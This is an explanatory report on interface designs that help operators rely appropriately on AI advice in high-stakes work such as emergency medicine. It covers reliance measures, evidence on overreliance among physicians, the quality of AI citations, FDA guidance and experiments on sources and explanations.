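# Evidence links, uncertainty displays, written justifications and cognitive forcing in interfaces for high-stakes AI use

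## Calibrated reliance on AI advice and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system offers an answer and a person, the operator, makes or approves the final decision. It is now used in medicine, public administration and security, where time is short and errors have serious consequences. The outcome depends heavily on whether the operator can tell good advice from bad. Operators often accept wrong advice and sometimes reject correct advice. One way to reduce both errors is to change the interface, meaning everything on the screen that comes between the AI's answer and the operator's decision.

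Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain. His physician enters the findings into a language model (an AI system that produces text), which diagnoses a heart attack and recommends starting a blood thinner. But the man actually has a tear in the wall of his aorta, which makes a blood thinner dangerous.

Four interface designs might help the physician notice. Evidence links connect each of the AI's claims to the document, passage or data that supposedly supports it, so the physician can open the heart tracing or the guideline paragraph behind the diagnosis. A structured uncertainty display is a fixed part of the screen that shows how likely the AI is to be wrong, and about which claims. In this case it might show a 60% probability of a heart attack and mark the chest X-ray reading as the weak point. An operator-written justification is a required field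 where the physician must explain, in their own words, why they accept the diagnosis before the drug order can go through. A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the operator reason. In the commit-first version, the physician records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

All four take some of the physician's time, and none is certain to change the decision. Testing whether they help requires a definition of good use of advice and a way to measure it.

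### Errors of reliance

The physician who orders the blood thinner is showing overreliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a physician suspects indigestion and sends home a patient whom the AI correctly diagnosed with a heart attack. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces both ideas to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which included the misuse and disuse of automation. People who overrate their own ability, or who have seen a machine fail, may keep ignoring it even where it is accurate, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

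Calibrated reliance, which most papers call "appropriate reliance", is accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. At the moment of decision, the physician does not know which kind of advice is on the screen. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that whether anyone could know depends on the errors. If the AI's errors are random, with no pattern that a person could recognise, scrutinising individual cases gains nothing, and the best policy is always to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. Scrutiny helps when the errors are systematic. For example, if a model regularly misses aortic tears in patients with abnormal heart tracings, an experienced physician can learn this pattern and watch for it. All four designs depend on the errors being systematic, or at least leaving some trace in the evidence.

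Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over available information that contradicts it. It is one cause of overreliance, but a physician who accepts a wrong answer with no contrary information has also overrelied, without showing automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces in clinical work. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, the physician orders the blood thinner despite having measured very different blood pressures in the man's two arms, which is a sign of an aortic tear. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. For example, nobody measures the blood pressure in the man's other arm because the AI's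 answer didn't mention blood pressure.

Errors of commission are much easier to stage in an experiment than errors of omission, since a researcher can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it. This probably skews the evidence toward errors of commission. The distinction also matters when choosing a design, because evidence links and confidence figures are attached to claims in the answer and can't reveal a claim that is missing. A commit-first step should work better for omissions, because the operator has to work through the case before seeing the AI's answer.

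Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can record. The two are often correlated, but either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who distrusts an adviser but still judges that following the advice is the best option, or who trusts the adviser in general but rejects one particular recommendation. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

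Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, 20 of which also collected ratings such as trust or confidence. They conclude that such ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Someone can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. So if a vendor finds that users trust an interface more after it adds a feature, that is not evidence that they use the advice better.

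### The two standard measures

An obvious way to score calibrated reliance is to count how often people ended up right when the AI was right, and how often they avoided its error when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view, and 10 of their 22 studies follow it. Schemmer and colleagues object that this count cannot distinguish judgement from coincidence. If a physician had already settled on a heart attack before the AI gave the same answer, their agreement does not show how the physician treats advice.

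The proposed remedy is to record, in order, the operator's own decision, the AI's advice, and the operator's final decision. The next step is to calculate two shares, using only the cases where either the operator's first decision or the advice was correct, but not both.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to right advice. The denominator is every case in which the operator was at first wrong and the AI was right.
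- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person who was right holds out against wrong advice. The denominator is every case in which the operator was at first right and the AI was wrong.

Both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means underreliance, a low RSR means overreliance, and a perfectly calibrated operator would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this in practice, because some errors are random. Their practical target is complementary performance, meaning that the operator with AI should be more accurate than either the operator or the AI alone.

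In their own experiment, about 200 people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, deciding once before and once after seeing the AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (RAIR) and kept their own answer despite wrong advice 71.9% of the time (RSR). A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Their RAIR was 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and their RSR of 69.5% was not reliably different from the first group's.

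A single accuracy score would not have shown where the change occurred, and a trust questionnaire would not have detected it, since average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. Neither group achieved complementary performance. Final accuracy with highlighting was 56.3%, not significantly higher than the accuracy of people working alone.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator and an AI consider the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60, only the AI is right in 20, only the operator is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. Alone, the operator gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. If the operator always chose the correct answer when only one of them was right, they would get 90 right.

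The operator then sees the AI's advice through interface A. They accept the advice in 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and keep their own answer in 4 of the 10 cases where only they were right. With interface B, which includes a feature that discourages quick acceptance, they accept the AI's right answer in 12 of the 20 cases and keep their own in 7 of the 10. We assume in the table that the operator never abandons an answer the AI agrees with, so the 10 cases that neither got right stay wrong.

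| Who is right at first | Cases | Finally right, interface A | Finally right, interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Only the operator | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 79 |

Interface A gives a RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 40%, while Interface B gives 60% and 70%. B makes the operator more sceptical of the AI's advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. With B, the operator gives up 3 right answers after wrong advice, down from 6 with A, but also rejects 3 more pieces of right advice. Accuracy is therefore the same with both interfaces, one case below what the AI would have scored alone. Measured by overreliance alone, B would be a clear success, because that measure leaves out the right advice the operator rejects.

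The general condition is simple enough to write down. Let A be the number of cases only the AI has right and H the number only the human operator has right. The pair beats the AI when

RSR × H > (1 − RAIR) × A

that is, when the right answers the operator rescues outnumber the right answers the operator throws away. In the example A is twice H, so RSR has to exceed twice the shortfall in RAIR. Interface A needed an RSR above 50% and got 40%. Interface B needed more than 80% and got 70%.

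The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose the operator alone is still right in 70 of 100 cases but the AI is now right in 95, with both right in 68, only the AI in 27, only the operator in 2 and neither in 3. Even an operator who rejects the AI's wrong advice in both cases where only the operator is right must accept its right advice in at least 26 of the 27 to beat the AI. With an AI that accurate, a design that makes people more suspicious of its advice in general will almost certainly lower accuracy.

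Interfaces with equal totals may still differ in value. If overturning a right decision does twice the harm of failing to correct a wrong one, interface B is better despite its 79. There may also be ethical reasons to weigh the errors unequally. Schemmer and colleagues think it makes a major difference whether the AI's advice led someone into a mistake or the person could not have solved the case anyway.

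Two other common measures are less useful in this example because they don't show whether decisions got better. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report an agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, and eight report a switch fraction, the share in which people change their first answer. If the operator and the AI gave the same wrong answer in the 10 cases neither got right, agreement falls from 91% under interface A to 85% under B, and switching falls from 21% to 15%.

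Even the phrase "overreliance rate" is ambiguous, because the same behaviour can produce different rates. Under interface A, the AI is wrong in 20 cases and the operator's final decision is wrong in 16 of them, so the traditional rate is 80%. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude the 10 cases in which the operator was wrong from the start, which leaves 6 wrong decisions in 10 cases, or 60%.

RAIR and RSR ignore cases where the person and the AI were both wrong at first, which may be the ones that matter most in high-stakes work. If an evidence link helped the physician discover that both first answers were wrong, this would not count toward either measure. Both measures also treat advice as simply right or wrong. A language model's answer may run to several paragraphs and be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, or it may reach the right conclusion through a false explanation.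 Counting the claims people accept and reject would make more sense for such answers, but it is harder.

To calculate either share, a researcher has to ask for a decision before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review did so. This commit-first step is itself one of the four designs, so participants receive that design whatever else the researcher meant to test. Operators who see the advice straight away may behave differently.

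### How common overreliance is

Nobody has a single figure for this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools. They give no overall rate, and observe that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions. One experiment they describe had 2,784 participants, who labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and less likely if they held favourable attitudes to AI. (The effort of correcting an answer is distinct from verification cost, the effort of checking it in the first place, but both push towards acceptance.)

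Incident records also cannot establish the rate of overreliance on AI, because they do not count the times people used AI without trouble. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that reports involving overreliance had increased as AI spread.

Among professionals, the most direct evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use both ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors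 in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

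Those averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases the researchers left unaltered, the loss on the altered ones averaged about 28 points, which is a lot for physicians recently trained in exactly this problem. However, the trial does not isolate overreliance as neatly as its title implies, because it had no group working without AI. Some of the gap comes from physicians who would have answered correctly on their own but were misled by wrong advice, and some from physicians who needed good advice to answer correctly. The published averages cannot separate the two. The researchers also made half the recommendations wrong, which is a sensible way to study how physicians respond to bad advice but does not show how often they encounter it.

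The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right. If the mammograms were equally difficult, these figures imply an RSR of very roughly 25% for the inexperienced readers and 55% for the very experienced ones.

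Mistakes in AI advice seem to do less damage when they are a real model's own. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians classified deposits in the neck arteries from written reports, with and without help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Of 800 readings by junior physicians, 33 (4.1%) were right without the AI and wrong with it, typically because the report was ambiguous or the boundary between categories was unclear. Over the same readings, the most frequent error fell from 88 instances without the AI to 21 with it.

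The 4% and the mammography figures are closer than they look. The number of harmful switches per 100 decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong when the operator would have been right, and on how often the operator then adopts the AI's answer. If there are 5 such cases per 100 decisions and the operator adopts the AI's answer in 75% of them, the result is just under 4 harmful switches. A low count may therefore reflect a good model more than a vigilant operator, and it gives little assurance that the operator will catch the model's errors.

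Seeing outcomes does not reliably correct this habit either. In the second experiment of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided which patients should receive a drug that was designed to have no effect, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not they received it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients an AI had classed as highly sensitive to the drug, compared with 37% of those classed as less sensitive.

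Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, but there are signs of it among physicians too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, found no significant gain from access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model available and 74% with conventional resources only, while the model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. The median scores do not show whether the physicians rejected much of the model's correct advice or never elicited it, but in either case a design aimed only at reducing overreliance would have done little to help them.

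Most of this evidence comes from written cases, where the facts are fixed and no patient is waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is an exception. It tested suggestions given by voice while the physician was still questioning the patient, and it also found a signal of overreliance. On written cases, at least, the interface can improve physicians' performance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reused the design of six cases, three with planted errors, with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who also saw cues about the likely accuracy of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

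## Evidence links: tying an AI's claims to sources

A source-linked justification is an answer in which every claim has an evidence link. In the chest-pain case, the physician can use a link to compare a claim about the heart tracing with the tracing itself, which the model did not generate.

A model-written explanation offers no such outside check, because it gives only the AI's own reasons. "The pain came on suddenly and the patient is 58, which points to a heart attack" may be sound reasoning, but the physician can test it only against what they already know. A reading list at the end of the answer points to outside sources, but the physician has to work out which document goes with which claim. A retrieval log records the searches the system ran and the documents it opened. It can help investigators reconstruct an error later, but some of the documents may not support anything in the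 answer.

A link is useful only if it has citation support, meaning that the linked source supports the claim. A supported claim may still be wrong if, for example, it was copied faithfully from an outdated guideline. A claim can also be correct but linked to the wrong paper.

### How systems produce the links

The usual method is to retrieve documents first and then answer from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Verifiable by Construction*, using four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model reads summaries of the guideline sections and picks the ones relevant to the question. A second model then reads those sections and writes a short answer. After each clinical claim, it adds a marker containing the name of a section and a few words copied from it. An interface can turn each marker into a small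 number that opens the quotation.

This method depends on the search finding the right passages. If the search misses the section on aortic tears, the answer can't cite it. Even when the search finds a passage, the model may not use it.

A model can also answer from memory first, with a separate search then looking for sources that support the answer. This works with any model, even one that never cites sources. However, the search tends to find passages that seem to support wrong claims, because the medical literature is large enough to contain something close to most of them. A system that attaches the nearest match will make those claims look well founded. A fairer search also looks for passages that contradict the claim.

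A third approach handles sentences that contain several claims. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present Summary Verification Space, a system for checking a finished summary of many documents. It breaks each sentence into claims that can be checked separately, searches the documents for relevant passages, and labels them as supporting or contradicting each claim. If the search finds nothing for a claim, the user can see that.

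Some researchers have also trained models to name their sources without searching, as in *Cite Pretrain* (2025). Of the short answers they examined from one such model, 6.2% cited the right document but were still wrong.

### Checking support automatically

A large study may involve thousands of links, so researchers usually use another model to check them. One option is a natural language inference model, which takes a passage and a claim and outputs 1 if the passage entails the claim and 0 if it does not. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim. "The patient's blood pressure was 150 in the right arm and 110 in the left" entails "the two arms differed" but not "the patient has an aortic tear".

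These models accept only short inputs. The procedure in *Cite Pretrain* therefore cuts each cited document into segments of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), picks the segments most relevant to the claim, and accepts the citation if any of them entails the claim. A claim whose support is spread over two segments can fail this test even though the document supports it.

General-purpose language models can also judge whether sources support a claim, and can give more detailed verdicts. Zhang and colleagues first use an ordinary program to confirm that each quotation occurs in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses. They then give a language model only the question, the claim and its quotations, and have it classify whether the quotations support the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradict it. They withhold the rest of the document to test whether a reader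 could verify the claim from the quotations alone.

The result can change considerably depending on which AI model judges the citations. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) used one model to estimate how many citations pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, and got 15.9%. A model from a different family gave 10.6%, a third lower. Most of the rates below also come from AI judges.

### Citation precision and recall

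Citation recall is the share of claims that their links, taken together, fully support. When recall is low, the operator can't check much of the answer through its links. Citation precision is the share of links that support the claim they belong to, and the operator wastes time on many of the links when it is low. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) illustrates why both measures are necessary with the example of a system that cites every page on the web for every statement, which would have high recall but low precision.

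Suppose the AI gives the physician four claims with five links.

| Claim | Link | What the linked source contains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The heart tracing is abnormal | 1 | The report on this patient's tracing, which describes the abnormality | Full |
| | 2 | Instructions for placing the electrodes | None |
| 2. The chest X-ray shows clear lungs and a normal aorta | 3 | The X-ray report, which describes clear lungs and does not mention the aorta | Partial |
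| 3. Guidelines recommend aspirin and heparin, a blood thinner, for this kind of heart attack | 4 | A guideline passage recommending aspirin | Partial |
| | 5 | A guideline passage recommending heparin | Partial |
| 4. Nothing in this patient's condition makes heparin dangerous | none | | None |

The links fully support claims 1 and 3, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. For precision, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* gives the formula

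precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

where N is the number of links and T_fs is the number that fully support their claim. T_ps is the number of partially supporting links that belong to a claim which no single link fully supports but which the links fully support together. Here T_fs is 1 (link 1) and T_ps is 2 (links 4 and 5), so precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Link 3 earns nothing because no link covers the part of claim 2 about the aorta.

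Other definitions can give different scores for the same answer. If a link counts only when it entails the whole claim by itself, as in *Cite Pretrain*, only link 1 passes and precision is 20%. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) uses a different definition that also gives 60%. It treats a link as irrelevant if the link can't support the claim alone and the other links would support the claim without it.

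Under that rule, adding a correct link can lower precision. Suppose the AI adds a sixth link, to a second passage recommending aspirin. Either aspirin passage could now be removed without loss, so both count as irrelevant and precision falls from 60% to 33%, although the answer is slightly better documented. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) criticises the rule for penalising answers with many citations and proposes a looser one. With the formula above, the sixth link would instead raise precision to 67%. Precision figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the definitions match.

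Neither measure accounts for how much a claim matters. In the example, the two claims without full support, that the aorta looks normal and that heparin is safe, are the ones that could kill the patient if wrong. An answer with 20 claims could leave the same two unsupported and still have a recall of 90%.

### How links fail, and how often

The most obvious failure is a source that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested web addresses that AI systems cited in response to research questions. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented and 5% to 18% did not open, a higher range because it includes pages that used to exist. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had the highest rates. This failure is also the easiest to fix, since a program can test whether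 an address opens. When the researchers gave the systems a tool to check links, the share of dead links fell below 1%, although the benefit depended on how well each system used the tool.

Biomedical agents are more likely to cite a real paper that doesn't support their claim than to invent a paper, at least when they can search databases directly. Jeong gave agents ten biomedical search tools and a set of unsolved research questions, and collected 4,863 citations. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, one judge found that 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, and a second judge put the figure at 10.6%.

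In one case, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly correct and the agent named the right trial, but its link led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Checking only that the link worked would not have revealed the error. A source can also be on the right topic but contradict the claim. A checklist in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes the case of an AI reporting a large benefit from a real trial that found none.

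Partial support seems to be more common than either of these failures. Zhang and colleagues put 222 synthetic clinical questions to 14 models, using the guideline system described above. The table gives the results for seven of them, as percentages of all the claims each model made. The last column shows the results after the researchers searched the sections the model had read for better quotations.

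| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

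The two lowest-ranked models often failed to provide a genuine quotation. Claude Opus 5 almost always provided one, but for about 60% of its claims the quotation covered only part of what the model had written. The second search recovered most of these claims, so the guidelines usually did support them and the model had quoted too little. That is reassuring about the accuracy of the answers, but readers see only the quotation and can easily mistake partial support for full support.

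Answers that draw on the open web do worse than the better models in that table, which worked from a small set of good documents. Wu and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), checked medical answers from seven models and found that between 50% and 90% were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

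Those two figures are compatible, although the first sounds much worse. If each statement independently has a 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements has an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. Vendors and critics can therefore describe the same system very differently, depending on whether they count statements or whole answers.

The last kind of failure is a link to a source that supports the answer but played no part in producing it. When a system answers first and searches afterwards, none of the sources it links to contributed to the answer. This failure can also happen when the system retrieves documents before answering. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also reports that Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the inner workings of such a model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether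 the statement came from the cited passage.

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to know. If the physician only wants to know whether the heart tracing is abnormal, a link to the tracing is enough, however the model arrived at the claim. But suppose the model diagnosed a heart attack from the man's age and symptoms and added the tracing afterwards. The physician may believe the diagnosis rests on the tracing and expect the AI to change its answer if the tracing turns out to belong to another patient. The entailment checks can't detect this problem because they only compare the passage with the claim.

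### An audit of 1,517 references

Even a link that supports its claim may lead to a poor source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, assessed the sources cited by nine widely used systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In July 2025 they asked each system the same 30 questions about sports, politics, geography, science and literature, and collected 1,517 references from the 270 answers. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on each of five criteria (how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was), for a maximum of 20.

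ChatGPT's references scored an average of 15.48, among the highest, while those of Hunyuan-TurboS, a Chinese model, scored lowest at 11.65. DeepSeek cited the most authoritative sources, but it gave only 2.1 references per answer, and its number of references varied the most between attempts. Claude gave exactly 10 every time, which the researchers attribute to a fixed rule. A fixed quota is questionable in an evidence display because some answers need far more sources than others.

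The scores don't measure how often the cited sources supported the claims. Relevance meant whether a source was on topic, so a reputable, up-to-date page on the right topic can score well without containing the claim it was cited for. Nonexistent references received the lowest marks for relevance and accuracy and were averaged with the rest, so the scores don't show how many there were. One researcher did the initial scoring and settled the final scores with a second. The systems have changed since July 2025, and none of the questions involved a high-stakes decision.

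### Ways of displaying the evidence

The effort needed to use a link depends on how the interface presents it. All nine systems in the audit placed references in the text, often as small numbers or icons. These take up almost no room, but the operator has to open the source and then find the relevant passage, which can take minutes if the source is a long guideline. Six systems also had a side panel, which has room for titles and other details and leaves the answer easy to read, but Ouyang and Narechania point out that it makes the references less prominent. Seven systems showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference, which helps the user judge the source but not necessarily the claim.

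Quoting the passage beside the claim saves the reader from searching for it. In the chest-pain example, the words "lungs clear, heart size normal" next to the claim about the aorta would let the physician see in a second or two that the passage doesn't mention the aorta. But quotations take up space, and keeping them short may mean leaving out the words that matter.

Claim-by-claim views go further by showing the evidence for and against each claim. Summary Verification Space puts the summary on one side of the screen and the source documents, shown as cards, on the other. Lines join each claim to the passages that support or contradict it, and one layout places the most relevant documents nearest the summary. This design suits an analyst reconciling 20 reports, and users judged summaries more accurately with it than with a plain list of documents. However, it seems very unlikely to be used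 in an emergency department.

A busy operator may be better served by a view that directs attention to the doubtful passages. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built one for writers working from 162 documents about climate change. Their program compares each quotation in the AI's answer with the source and underlines it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opens the source at the relevant passage.

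Of 1,340 quotations, the program marked 84 in yellow or red. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 79 were faulty: 37 were fabrications, 36 had the wrong source and 6 were paraphrases. A writer who checked a warning would therefore rarely have wasted the effort. But the researchers did not check the 1,256 green quotations, so we don't know how many faulty ones the program missed. If 5% of them were faulty, it would have missed about 63 and caught 79.

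A green line also means only that the quoted words appear in the document. The words may not support the sentence around them, and partial support was the main weakness of the stronger models in the clinical test. An operator could easily take green to mean that the claim is correct. Marking unsupported claims rather than misquoted words would require an entailment check, and such checks make errors.

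### The FDA's test of independent review

American law on medical software includes a similar idea. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so its makers do not have to meet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the FDA issued in January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the exclusion. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations that such software presents", so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

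The FDA recommends several ways to meet this criterion. Developers should state who the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or corrupted data. Clinicians should be able to identify the underlying sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. For drug-interaction alerts, the FDA suggests a direct link to an up-to-date source, which this report would call an evidence link. It also warns against overloading clinicians and advises putting the information most relevant to the decision first.

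One of the FDA's examples of software that passes the test lists treatment options for kidney failure. It names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. A program that suggests mammogram follow-up fails the test, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Clinicians can't see which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables drove the recommendation, and they don't know enough about the training data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The FDA regulates products that fail the test as devices rather than banning them.

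The criterion is broader than citation support because it also covers the patient's data and how the developers validated the software. But it is weaker in that the guidance sets no minimum for the share of claims that sources must support, and it concerns what clinicians can review, not what they do review. A language model that quoted guidelines as incompletely as some in the clinical test might still appear to meet the criterion. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a separate discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI and monitor those devices once they are on the market.

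Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, however good its links are. The FDA reasons that in an emergency, clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the earlier version of the guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, and that the agency still has not defined which decisions count as time-critical. The chest-pain case is fairly clear, though, because one of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses reported heart-tracing measurements and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.

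## Whether evidence links help people catch wrong answers

A link prevents an error only when someone uses it, and even then it can fail. For an evidence link to stop the physician from ordering the blood thinner, four premises have to hold:

1. The source exposes the error. If the AI claims that the aorta looks normal, the X-ray report has to contradict this, or at least not mention the aorta.
2. The physician opens the source.
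3. The physician can judge it, which means seeing that the report doesn't support the claim and knowing why that matters.
4. The physician changes the decision.

A link prevents an error only if all four steps succeed, so one weak step limits the benefit of improving the others. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, the source exposes the error 80% of the time, the operator opens it 25% of the time, judges it correctly 80% of the time and acts on that judgement 90% of the time. The link then prevents 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 14%, of the errors. Perfecting every step except opening would raise this only to 25%, while increasing the opening rate alone to 65% would raise it to 37%. Most of these figures are invented, but the 25% opening rate is close to the rate found in the most direct experiment on the question.

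### The effect of adding sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recruited 308 American adults online and gave each eight factual questions with two possible answers. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong.

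Some of Theta's answers were a single sentence. Others also had a model-written paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Each participant saw all four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
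|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by about 6. This is better than a general increase in scepticism, which would have lowered both. Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they made people more likely to agree but no better at telling the two apart. People accepted wrong answers that had both an explanation and sources 76.9% of the time, almost as often as wrong answers that had neither.

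Even in the best condition, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. This was partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so a wrong answer from Theta often matched what the participant already believed. A physician reading about chest pain would already know much more about the subject. Kim and colleagues also did not record what participants thought before they saw Theta's answer, so the data can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR.

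Whether to include the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants got 52.6% of questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and the explanation. If the same agreement rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, participants would get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. At those rates, adding the explanation would improve accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, as most systems in professional use should be.

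The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In 1,000 cases with the 90% AI, if the explanation were left out, operators would accept about 9 fewer pieces of wrong advice but reject about 58 more pieces of right advice. Leaving it out is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of advice about a blood thinner, but probably not of advice about a routine benefits claim. With or without the explanation, operators would do much worse than the AI alone.

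### Whether the source exposes the error

Kim and colleagues found that Theta's sources were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. That is unusually good, because in practice many links don't support their claims, as the previous section described. An operator who notices an unsupported claim might catch an error, but might also reject a true claim that was badly cited.

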